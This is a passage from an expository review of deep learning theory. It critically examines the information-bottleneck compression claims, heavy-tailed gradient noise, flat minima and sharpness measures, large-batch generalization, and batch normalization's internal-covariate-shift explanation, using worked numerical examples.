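These results count against the two-phase claim as a general law. They do not show that any of the estimators is correct, because all of them need an assumption about bins or noise. Saxe and colleagues stress that a more accurate estimator would not remove the need for such an assumption.

To test the generalization claim, they looked for networks that compressed or didn't, and that generalized well or didn't, and found all four combinations. The original tanh network compressed and generalized. The same kind of network, trained on only 30% of the data, compressed but overfitted. The other two combinations came from linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly for a given amount of assumed noise. None of these compressed, but some generalized acceptably and others overfitted badly.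 Compression, at least as measured this way, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

The claim that SGD noise causes compression was easier to test. Saxe and colleagues trained with the full dataset at every step, which removes all randomness from the updates, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with SGD. In ReLU networks that did not compress, the gradients still changed from mostly signal to mostly noise, as predicted. The theoretical argument also has a gap. Diffusion describes how the weights would vary from one training run to another, whereas H(X|T) describes the uncertainty about the input given a layer of one particular network. There is no general reason why maximizing the randomness of the weights should maximize H(X|T).

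Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues supported part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs first grew and then shrank. So networks can discard irrelevant details, as Tishby had proposed, but this happened while the network was fitting the useful inputs, not in a separate later phase. The information plane does not show this because its horizontal axis is I(X;T), the information about the whole input, which did not fall.

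### Replies, and a fault in the ReLU measurement

The dispute began on the public forum where reviewers were discussing an early version of the critique. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with the additional estimators and still saw no compression. Noshad and colleagues later analyzed the disputed example with another estimator and did see compression.

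Further studies did not settle the matter. Of the 21 that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six negative studies, by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, used ensembles of infinitely wide networks, where the information is easier to compute.

The critics' ReLU measurement had a weakness. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) pointed out that the largest activation can differ by a factor of up to 100 between layers and between stages of training. If the bins have to cover the largest value overall, nearly all the activations in a layer with smaller values may fall into the lowest bin. An increase in measured information may then reflect only growth in the activations.

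Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the bin edges separately for each layer and each stage of training, so every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They trained 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Some compressed, some only gained information, and some did neither. Averaged over all 50, information about the input stayed nearly constant during training. Networks using several other activation functions that do not flatten at both ends, including ELU and Swish, compressed on average. Compression therefore does not require flattening at both ends, although tanh networks still compressed the most.

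In the one-unit ReLU model, adaptive bins would stretch along with the activations, so the measured information would be the same whether the weight was large or small, and the rise in the table's last column would vanish. This suggests that the steady rise in ReLU networks and the late fall in tanh networks were both partly caused by fixed bins. The adaptive value is not necessarily the true one, though, because the two methods ignore different distinctions between activations, and nobody has shown which distinctions matter to the network.

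The results on generalization were less favorable to the theory. Compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy, either across ReLU networks or across activation functions. Compression in the output layer did, but this is unsurprising because an output layer that is close to the correct label has little room for other information about the input. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, increased compression and prevented overfitting in ReLU networks. This is consistent with the generalization claim, but the intervention is confounded because the penalty changes the size of the weights as well as the measured information.

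### Clusters of activations, and exact measurements

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the question of which noise to assume by putting real noise into the network. They added a small Gaussian random number to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. Mutual information then has a well-defined, finite value that can change. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. A convolutional network on MNIST made about 50 validation errors with or without noise of standard deviation 0.05.

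An example with one tanh unit shows how the noise level determines whether an analyst sees compression. The unit receives four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the positive class. When noise is low and all four outputs are far enough apart to distinguish, the unit carries 2 bits. Training increases the weight and moves the steep part of tanh between 1 and 3. The outputs for −3 and −1 then merge near the lower end, which leaves 1.5 bits, and later the output for 1 joins them, which leaves about 0.8 bits. With more noise, the outputs for the three negative-class inputs overlap from the beginning, so the information only rises as the output for 3 separates from them. The unit can learn the same thing in both cases.

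In the noisy version of the original 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network, information also fell when the activations for inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. Binned entropy followed the same trend, because clustered activations occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier studies of noiseless networks had measured clustering. On this reading, those studies observed a real effect but misinterpreted it as a loss of information.

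The flat ends of the activation function are not the only cause of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear version of the original network, where several clusters formed and the activations collapsed onto fewer dimensions. Saxe and colleagues had seen no compression in their own linear networks, so that result was specific to their setting. Their task had no preferred directions in the input, and they acknowledged that real data might behave differently.

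Clustering did not explain generalization either. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the tanh units away from their flat ends, compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without it. Without the penalty, the test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes through the training data, while two layers were still compressing.

Lorenzen and colleagues made the measurement exact in a different way. They trained networks with 8-bit quantization, which limits each activation to 256 values. Because the networks themselves are discrete, their states can be counted directly without further binning. On the original task, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer compressed in both tanh and ReLU networks. The last hidden layer of the tanh networks also compressed, while the earlier ones stayed close to the 12-bit maximum. The hidden layers of the ReLU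 networks showed no compression phase.

That supports a narrow version of each position. The compression in the last tanh layer did not come only from binning the activations afterwards, and its absence in ReLU layers did not come only from badly chosen bins. But most of the compression in the original plot depended on coarse measurement. Thirty bins correspond to slightly less than 5 bits of precision per unit. When Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks with only 4 bits, the information planes looked more like the original ones, but the networks fitted the data less well, so the original bins had probably erased differences that the network was using.

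The exact method reveals little about larger networks. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues saw slight compression in ReLU layers only after narrowing one layer to two units, which limited the network's accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but mutual information stayed at its maximum in nearly all of their layers. Goldfeld and colleagues had the same problem with a convolutional network. Even with two bins per unit, a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so almost every one of 10,000 images gets its own. Clustering was still visible in individual units and in the distances between images of the same digit.

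### The two phases in language models

Ordinary binning is also impractical for a language model. For a 512-token text, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, a family of openly released models, has about 168 million activations (512 tokens × 64 layers × 5,120 activations). Tracking 50 bins for each would require more than 8 billion entries per text. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used a less demanding method called *soft entropy*.

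The method takes the activation vector that a layer produces for each token and divides it by its length, which places it on a sphere and keeps only its direction. The analyst picks 100 random reference points on the sphere and computes the cosine between each vector and each point, which is highest for points in a similar direction. A softmax turns each vector's cosines into 100 weights, which spread the vector among the nearby points instead of putting it into a single bin. Averaging these weights over all tokens gives one distribution for the layer, and its entropy is high if the vectors point in many different directions.

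Before the softmax, the method divides the cosines by a *temperature* ε, which sets how sharply it favors the nearest points. Conklin and colleagues choose it according to the length d of the vectors and the number m of reference points, approximately

ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m).

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cosine with a random point is typically about 0.016 in size, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Without rescaling, all 100 weights would be nearly equal for every vector. The formula gives a temperature of about 0.005, which turns a cosine of 0.016 into a score of about 3 and makes the weights differ clearly.

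Calculating mutual information also requires the entropy for a given input. A language model's input is the entire preceding text, and most long texts occur only once in a sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore use *backoff*, which replaces the full context with a shorter one that occurs often enough. At the token level, they group the vectors by current token, compute the entropy within each group, and subtract the weighted average of these entropies from the overall entropy. They measure information about the output in the same way, grouping by the next token. They also repeat the analysis with sequences of two, three and four tokens.

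On 10,000 samples of web text, OLMo2 with 7 billion parameters went through both phases. Its vectors first gained information about the output, then began to lose information about the input as the model's loss started to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated without sustained compression.

These results answer several of the old objections. OLMo2 has no tanh hidden layers whose flat ends could produce the effect. The first step gives every vector the same length, so growing activations cannot create or hide compression, a problem Chelombiev and colleagues found with fixed bins. Soft assignment to 100 points also prevents every input from getting its own bin. The pattern persisted with 50 reference points and with two other collections of text.

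The analyst still chooses the smoothing, which is not part of the model. The temperature determines which differences between vectors count, just as bin width did, and the published robustness checks do not vary it separately. Discarding the length of the vectors removes any information that the model stores there. Goldfeld and colleagues' interpretation also still applies. A fall in soft entropy shows that the arrangement of the directions has changed, and the model may still be able to recover the details that the estimate ignores.

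Backoff adds a problem that the small networks did not have, because a token's vector depends on all the preceding text but the token-level estimate counts only the current token as input. If the vectors for "bank" come to differ more between texts about rivers and texts about money, the current token predicts them less well and I(X;T) falls. The estimate would then show compression even though the model was using more of its input. Conklin and colleagues' results fit this reading, since models with proportionally less token information and more information about nearby context did better on benchmarks. They also found two phases with longer sequences, but there the model lost information about both the input and the output, whereas in the original theory it loses only information about the input.

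Backoff also weakens their conclusion that models approach "optimal" compression. They measure this by the ratio of output information to input information, which they take to be at most 1. That limit holds if the vectors depend only on X. But backoff cuts X down to the last few tokens, while the vectors also depend on earlier text, so the limit is no longer guaranteed.

Across 47 openly available models, this ratio correlated at 0.52 with average benchmark performance, but its correlation with performance on a test of following precise instructions was close to zero. Conklin and colleagues did not try to increase or prevent compression during training, so their data cannot show that compression improves performance. They also did not test whether gradient noise causes compression. The evidence for the claims about generalization and noise is therefore about as strong as it was after the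 small-network experiments.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. The pattern was reversed in Pythia, an older family of models, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little text, since both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. That OLMo2 model may have had too much text to compress for its size. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and the two families differ in more than the amount of data. Testing it would require training models of several sizes on several amounts of the same text.

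## Gradient noise and flat minima: conclusions that depended on the measure

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the randomness of SGD causes a network to compress its representation of its input. A more popular idea is that this randomness leads training to *flat minima*, where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. Networks at flat minima supposedly do better on new data than networks at sharp ones. Researchers tested this idea by measuring gradient noise and flatness, but other factors affected both measurements.

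### Heavy-tailed noise and wide valleys

The gradient noise of a batch is the difference between its gradient and the gradient over the full dataset. Theorists usually treat this noise as Gaussian because a batch gradient is an average over many examples, and by the central limit theorem such averages approach a Gaussian if the variance is finite. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that extreme values are far too common for the noise to be Gaussian.

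They modeled the noise with *α-stable* distributions, which have a *tail index* α between 0 and 2. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2. For α below 2, the probability density of a large value x falls off as 1/|x|^(α+1), so slowly that the variance is infinite.

The tail index α matters because it changes how the weights can leave a valley in the loss. Gaussian noise moves them in many small steps, so they have to climb the valley's wall, and the expected escape time grows exponentially with the wall's height. Width matters much less, so Gaussian noise should favor deep valleys over wide ones. With α below 2, the weights occasionally make large jumps and can leave without climbing. In the limit of small noise, the escape time then depends on the valley's width, not its depth. In one dimension, if two valleys meet at a barrier and one minimum is three times as far from it as the other, the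 weights spend 3^α times as long in the wider valley, or about 3.3 times for α = 1.1, however deep the narrow valley is.

The measured index was 1.1 to 1.2 in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.1 in convolutional ones. Larger batches barely changed it, which was surprising because averaging over more examples should make the noise more Gaussian.

### What the estimator assumes

The estimator relies on a property of sums. Adding up n independent α-stable values widens the distribution by a factor of n^(1/α), so a sum of 100 values is typically 10 times as large as a single value if α = 2, and 100 times as large if α = 1. The analyst divides a long list of values into blocks of K₁, adds up each block and computes

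1/α = (average log |block sum| − average log |single value|) / log K₁.

This method works if the values are independent draws from one α-stable distribution. Şimşekli and colleagues found it accurate on simulated values of that kind. For the networks, they combined the noise from all parameters and batches into one list, as if every parameter had noise of the same size.

Suppose instead that every parameter has Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of them and 10 for the rest. *Kurtosis*, a common measure of heavy tails, is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, so each parameter has a kurtosis of 3. The pooled values have a variance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 and a fourth moment of 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10,000) = 3,002.7, so their kurtosis is 3,002.7/10.9², or about 25.

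The tail-index estimator is wrong in the same way. If the two groups are shuffled together, it returns an index of about 1.4 with blocks of 100 values and about 1.65 with blocks of 10,000, although an α-stable distribution would give the same answer for any block size. Correlation between parameters can lower the estimate further. If the values in a block of 100 are always equal to one another, their sum is 100 times each value, and the estimator returns 1 even for Gaussian noise.

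Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected to the assumptions that gradient noise is α-stable and that its coordinates are independent and identically distributed.

### Measuring across batches

Isolating the effect of random batches on training requires holding the weights fixed and comparing batches. Panigrahi and colleagues drew 1,000 batches at regular points during training, projected each batch's gradient noise onto 1,000 random directions, and ran standard tests for a Gaussian distribution along each direction. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training. With batches of 256 it looked Gaussian only early on, and with batches of 32 it never did.

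Projection sums contributions from many parameters, which alone can make a distribution look more Gaussian. But sums of α-stable values stay α-stable, and the tests rejected simulated α-stable noise with an index between about 0.2 and 1.8. The same property makes α-stable noise unlikely even at batch size 32, because it should have persisted at 4,096.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, compared the two ways of measuring directly. They recorded the gradient of every parameter of a small convolutional network for 5,000 batches of 100 images without updating the weights. On CIFAR-10, with random weights, they got these results:

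| What the test compares | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, within one batch | 81.8% of batches | 0.3% of batches |
| All batches, for one parameter | 0% of parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

The heavy tail therefore came mostly from differences between parameters. This doesn't make the noise exactly Gaussian. At the 5% significance level that Xie and colleagues used, about 95% of parameters with truly Gaussian noise should have passed the test, but the share that passed was well below that even with batches of 1,000.

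With a finite training set, gradient noise at fixed weights cannot have infinite variance, because there are only finitely many possible batches. In *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) proved that common networks also have finite gradient variance on data from a continuous distribution, if the data have finite fourth moments. The central limit theorem then applies, and the worst-case error of the Gaussian approximation shrinks as the inverse square root of the batch size. They attribute the remaining heavy tails to batches that are too small.

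In a longer paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, the original team (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2019) made a partial concession. They corrected a histogram that had mixed noise from all stages of training. In the new version, the noise resembled a Gaussian at the first step and became heavy-tailed by the last. They also tested whether the noise was α-stable. It passed on MNIST and sometimes narrowly failed on CIFAR-10, but the test used the same tail-index estimator, so it is not independent support.

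### Whether the shape of the noise matters

Even if SGD's gradient noise is heavy-tailed, the heavy tails might not be what helps networks generalize. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* by replacing SGD's noise with Gaussian noise that matched its covariance, meaning its size in each direction and the correlations between parameters. To produce this noise, they computed the loss on the whole training set but gave each example a random Gaussian weight. On three image datasets, networks trained this way generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD.

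This experiment removed the proposed cause and the effect remained, which is much stronger evidence than a measurement of tails. It covered only image classifiers, the largest a ResNet-18. Şimşekli and colleagues found similar evidence. When they raised the ratio of learning rate to batch size in a network trained on MNIST, test error fell under both loss functions they tried. The tail index rose under one and fell under the other, so they concluded that a lower index could not account for the improvement.

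There is also little direct evidence of jumps between valleys. Şimşekli and colleagues saw a sudden drop in accuracy early in training, when the estimated index was lowest, but they could not tell whether the weights had moved to another valley or to another part of the same one. Wu, Hu and colleagues point out that loss and accuracy rarely jump once training has reached a minimum.

The covariance of the noise still seems to matter. In earlier experiments, networks generalized worse when trained with noise that matched SGD's in size but lacked its correlations between parameters. Xie and colleagues found that this covariance follows its own power law. In their small convolutional networks, the variance along the k-th noisiest direction fell roughly as 1/k^1.3, so the tenth direction had about a twentieth of the variance of the first.

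Heavy tails can also appear in the weights when the data have none. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives an example of one-weight regression on normally distributed data, where each step of SGD multiplies the weight by 1 − X²/2 and adds a random term. The factor exceeds 1 in size only when the input X is beyond ±2, about 5% of the time, but a run of such inputs can make the weight very large. The predicted power law has an exponent of about 2.9, which gives a finite variance. Even with ten million steps, a statistical test could not rule out a log-normal distribution.

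Researchers still apply the same tail-index estimator to gradient noise. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) applied it separately to each type of weight matrix in a language model with 287 million parameters. The index was near 2 in the attention layers but between 1.18 and 1.27 in the feed-forward output matrices. The paper presents these figures only as descriptive. Pooling within one matrix can still mix different noise levels, and the feed-forward output matrices receive squared ReLU activations, which are often zero and sometimes large. This mixing may explain part of the low index. Following individual parameters across batches would be a better test.

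*Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports results consistent with an index of about 1.5 in a 70-million-parameter model. Heavy tails also remain a popular explanation for why Adam outperforms SGD on language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, by Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), uses heavy tails to explain the advantage of Lion and Muon over AdamW.

### Flat minima and the rescaling problem

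The preference for flat minima goes back to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarizes the argument that a model at a flat minimum is simple, in the sense that it has a short description, because its weights can be written with low precision without hurting performance. Another argument assumes that the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss, slightly shifted. In a parabolic valley with curvature λ, a shift of δ raises the loss by ½λδ². A shift of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but by 0.5 if it is 100.

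Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2017), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that networks trained with large batches ended up at sharper minima and did worse on test data than networks trained with small batches, even though both fitted the training data about equally well. Their explanation was that the gradient noise from small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the usual measures of sharpness can change while the network's outputs stay the same. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without affecting any output. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, trained to return 1 for an input of 1. Its loss is

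L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The second derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂², and with respect to w₂ it is w₁². Their sum, the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), is a standard measure of sharpness. At (1, 1) the trace is 1 + 1 = 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 0.01 + 100, or about 100. Both networks multiply their input by 1, so they make the same predictions on all data, but the second is about 50 times as sharp. At (100, 0.01) the trace would be about 10,000.

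The shift argument fails here because it assumes that a change of 0.1 is equally serious for every weight. That change alters a weight of 1 by 10% but can double a weight of 0.1.

This rules out any law in which test error depends on the trace alone. The two could still be correlated among trained networks, because training does not reach all equivalent settings equally often. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent is unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/0.1 = 20, so it could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). The learning rate may therefore be a confounder, since lowering it allows sharper minima whether or not it also affects generalization.

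One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying each second derivative by the square of its weight and summing gives w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁², which is 2 at both points. *Adaptive sharpness*, the best-known measure of this kind, allows larger changes to larger weights.

Another reply comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network whose weights have been randomly perturbed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that these bounds are more robust because they combine sharpness with the size of the weights, and a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. In the two-weight example, however, the trace and the squared weight norm are both w₁² + w₂², so they rise and fall together. The bound would therefore be looser at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). It would still be valid, but a loose bound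 is not evidence that a network generalizes badly.

### Tests on many networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) compared over 40 possible predictors of generalization on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different hyperparameters. Measures based on sharpness were among the best, especially those that scaled the perturbation to the size of each weight. This was good evidence that sharpness helps predict how well small image classifiers generalize.

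The result did not carry over to larger and more varied models. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers, including image models trained from scratch and pretrained models fine-tuned on images or text. Overall, sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some cases and hurt it in others. On data unlike the training data, sharper models often generalized better.

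These measures were designed to be unaffected by rescaling, so Dinh's objection cannot explain the failure. The earlier correlation seems to have depended at least partly on the setting. Jiang and colleagues also varied hyperparameters, but in a family of networks where changes that reduced sharpness also tended to improve generalization.

### The large-batch gap

The other half of Keskar's claim, that large batches generalize worse, had a simpler problem. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data takes about 195 updates at a batch size of 256 but only 10 at 5,000, so a large-batch network trained for the same number of passes gets about a twentieth as many updates. If the learning rate is also the same, it has far less opportunity to move away from its initial weights.

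Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train Longer, Generalize Better*, gave large-batch networks more updates and adjusted the learning rate. The gap in generalization between large-batch and small-batch training disappeared, so they attributed it to the number of updates and not to batch size itself. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, tuned the hyperparameters separately for each batch size across many combinations of model and dataset. They found no evidence that larger batches worsen performance on new data, and traced most of the disagreement in the literature to differences in tuning and compute budgets.

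The original comparison was therefore confounded, because changing the batch size also changed the number of updates and how well the learning rate suited the batch size. Large batches can still do worse in practice when an engineer has a fixed number of passes over the data and no time to retune.

Wu, Hu and colleagues closed the gap another way, by adding extra noise to large-batch training. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 then generalized as well as it did with small batches. But they tuned the size of the added noise, an adjustment that ordinary large-batch training did not have. Their result shows that noise can make up for the effects of a large batch on that task, but it does not rule out that longer training can too.

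### Sharpness-aware training

The most practical argument for flatness is *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each step, SAM moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This penalizes minima with steep surroundings. SAM often improves image classifiers, and researchers have extended it to other models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites Keskar, Dinh and Jiang among the work that justifies seeking flatter minima, although Dinh raised an objection.

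SAM's success shows that its updates help, but is weaker evidence that they help by making the final minimum flatter. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularized networks, including those trained with SAM, often ended up at sharper minima. The sharper minima sometimes came with better accuracy and calibration. In simple classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes also raised sharpness in networks that generalized perfectly. The sharpness of a good solution may therefore depend on the function the network has to learn.

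*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) tested SAM on grokking in modular arithmetic. Networks trained with SAM alone were much flatter but still only memorized. Weight decay alone led to generalization, and adding SAM made it happen sooner. The paper also constructs memorizing and generalizing solutions with the same Hessian trace, so flatness by that measure cannot explain the difference between them.

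That is strong evidence against flatness as a sufficient cause of generalization, at least on arithmetic tasks. Flatness could still be necessary, as *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues. Equal traces also don't guarantee equal flatness by every measure. Rescaling changes the trace, so a measure that adjusts for the size of the weights might still separate the two kinds of solution. To show that flatness itself matters, an experiment would have to change such a measure while keeping the learning rate, weight decay and number of updates equally well tuned.

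## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Large batches seemed to generalize worse partly because changing the batch size also changed the number of updates. The effects of batch normalization are also confounded, and they are harder to separate. Adding it to a network usually speeds up training, but it changes so many things at once that the speedup is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

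### The method and its first explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that standardizes each unit's values across the current batch:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), y = γx̂ + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, so it can restore any scale and offset. If a unit takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples, the mean and variance are both 5, and the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. After training, fixed averages replace the batch mean and variance.

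Every update to a network's lower layers changes the distribution of inputs to the higher layers. Ioffe and Szegedy named this *internal covariate shift* and argued that it slows training because the higher layers have to keep readjusting. It can also push sigmoid units into the flat ends of their curve, where gradients vanish. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of each unit's input, so they expected it to speed up training by keeping the distributions stable.

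Ioffe and Szegedy tested whether batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift by plotting the inputs to one typical sigmoid unit in a network trained on MNIST. The inputs drifted much less with normalization. They also trained an image classifier called Inception on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps needed to reach 72.2% accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. Another version needed only 2.1 million, but it had a learning rate five times as high and six other changes, including weaker regularization and more thorough shuffling of the images.

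Even the version with no other changes is a confounded intervention, for reasons Ioffe and Szegedy describe themselves. If the weights feeding the unit double, its values become 4, 8, 12 and 16 but the normalized values stay the same, so the output doesn't depend on the overall size of those weights. The gradient for the doubled weights is half as large, so a step with the same learning rate changes them by a quarter as much relative to their size. Normalization also stops small changes from growing as they pass through the layers, which allows higher learning rates. And it adds noise, because an example's output depends on the rest of its batch. A value of 6 becomes 0.45 in the batch above but 0.58 in a batch of 2, 6, 6 and 6. Any of these effects could improve training even if stable distributions had no benefit.

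The theory was also too vague to test as stated. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the original paper never specifies how to measure the change in a distribution. They add that the paper misuses the term "covariate shift", which in statistics means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. That relation can easily change for a hidden layer as the layers below it learn.

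Other researchers nevertheless treated the theory as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" in training deep networks, and Lipton and Steinhardt quote another paper that calls the problem "well-known". *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) calls it "a known issue", five years after the first direct test of the theory.

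### Adding covariate shift on purpose

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) ran that test in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalization and 80% without it. In a third network, they made the distributions unstable by adding noise right after each normalization layer. At every training step, they drew a new shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale between 1 and 1.25 for each unit, and varied both a little from example to example.

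The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized network and better than the one without normalization, even though its layer input distributions were less stable than in either. If batch normalization helped by stabilizing layer inputs, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

The next normalization layer can undo much of the noise, so the noise disturbed the network less than it might seem. In the example above, a scale of 1.2 and a shift of 0.4 turn the normalized values into −1.21, −0.14, 0.94 and 2.01. If these values reached the next normalization layer unchanged, it would restore the original four exactly. In a real network the correction is incomplete. A ReLU comes first, and the shift changes which values it sets to zero. Each unit also has its own scale, which changes the balance between units, and the part of the noise that varies between examples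 survives. But the largest part of the disturbance is the same for every example in the batch, and batch normalization removes that kind of change.

A network without normalization has no such correction. The average scale of 1.125 would by itself multiply the activations by about 6.6 over 16 layers. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to their unnormalized network, it failed to train at all. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that each layer needs inputs with a stable mean and variance, but it is compatible with the claim that normalization helps by keeping disturbances from building up across layers. The noise also differed from the shift in the original theory, because it was random at each step, while updates to the lower layers can move the distributions steadily in one direction.

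Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shifts that updates cause. They computed a layer's gradient, updated only the layers below it, and computed the gradient again on the same batch. They defined internal covariate shift as the length of the difference between the two gradients. In the network at the start of this report, which has one hidden unit and two weights of 0.5, the gradient for the second weight is −0.5. After the first weight has moved to 0.55, the gradient is −0.495, so the shift is 0.005.

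By this definition, batch normalization left the shift in VGG networks about the same or increased it. The difference was greatest in 25-layer linear networks trained on the full dataset at every step. The unnormalized network had almost no shift, while in the normalized one the gradients before and after the lower layers' update were almost uncorrelated. The normalized network still trained much better. This measure depends on how far the lower layers move in one update, so a network that learns faster may show more shift for that reason alone. It is therefore doubtful that normalization makes internal covariate shift worse in general, but it is also hard to see how reducing this shift could explain why normalization helps.

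Santurkar and colleagues also tried dividing each unit's centered values by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value or the maximum. These methods do not hold the variance constant, and the distributions shifted more than in a network with no normalization. Training still improved about as much as with batch normalization, and in linear networks dividing by the average absolute value worked even better. This is evidence against the explanation that normalization helps by stabilizing distributions. It does not rule out normalization's other effects, because all of these methods still cancel the overall scale of the weights.

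### The smoother landscape and the edge of stability

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss *smoother*, so that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, which makes larger steps safe. Early in training, gradients changed less along the update direction in the normalized VGG network than in the unnormalized one, by a factor of almost 100.

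They also proved a bound for the case of one added normalization layer. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output for example i, in a batch of m examples. With normalization, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the unit's values before normalization is at most

(γ²/σ²) [Σgᵢ² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²/m].

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would raise all the values together or spread them further apart. Normalization cancels both changes, so those parts have no effect on the loss. But if σ is smaller than γ, the factor in front can outweigh the reduction from subtracting them.

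Results for whole networks are mixed. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, calculated that batch normalization flattens the loss of multilayer networks and raises the largest usable learning rate. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) found that stacking many normalization layers makes gradients explode.

Measurements of smoothness during training have a different problem. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) showed that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there.

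At this limit, the weights begin to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss spikes. The loss still falls overall, though unevenly, whereas on a parabola training would diverge. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness.

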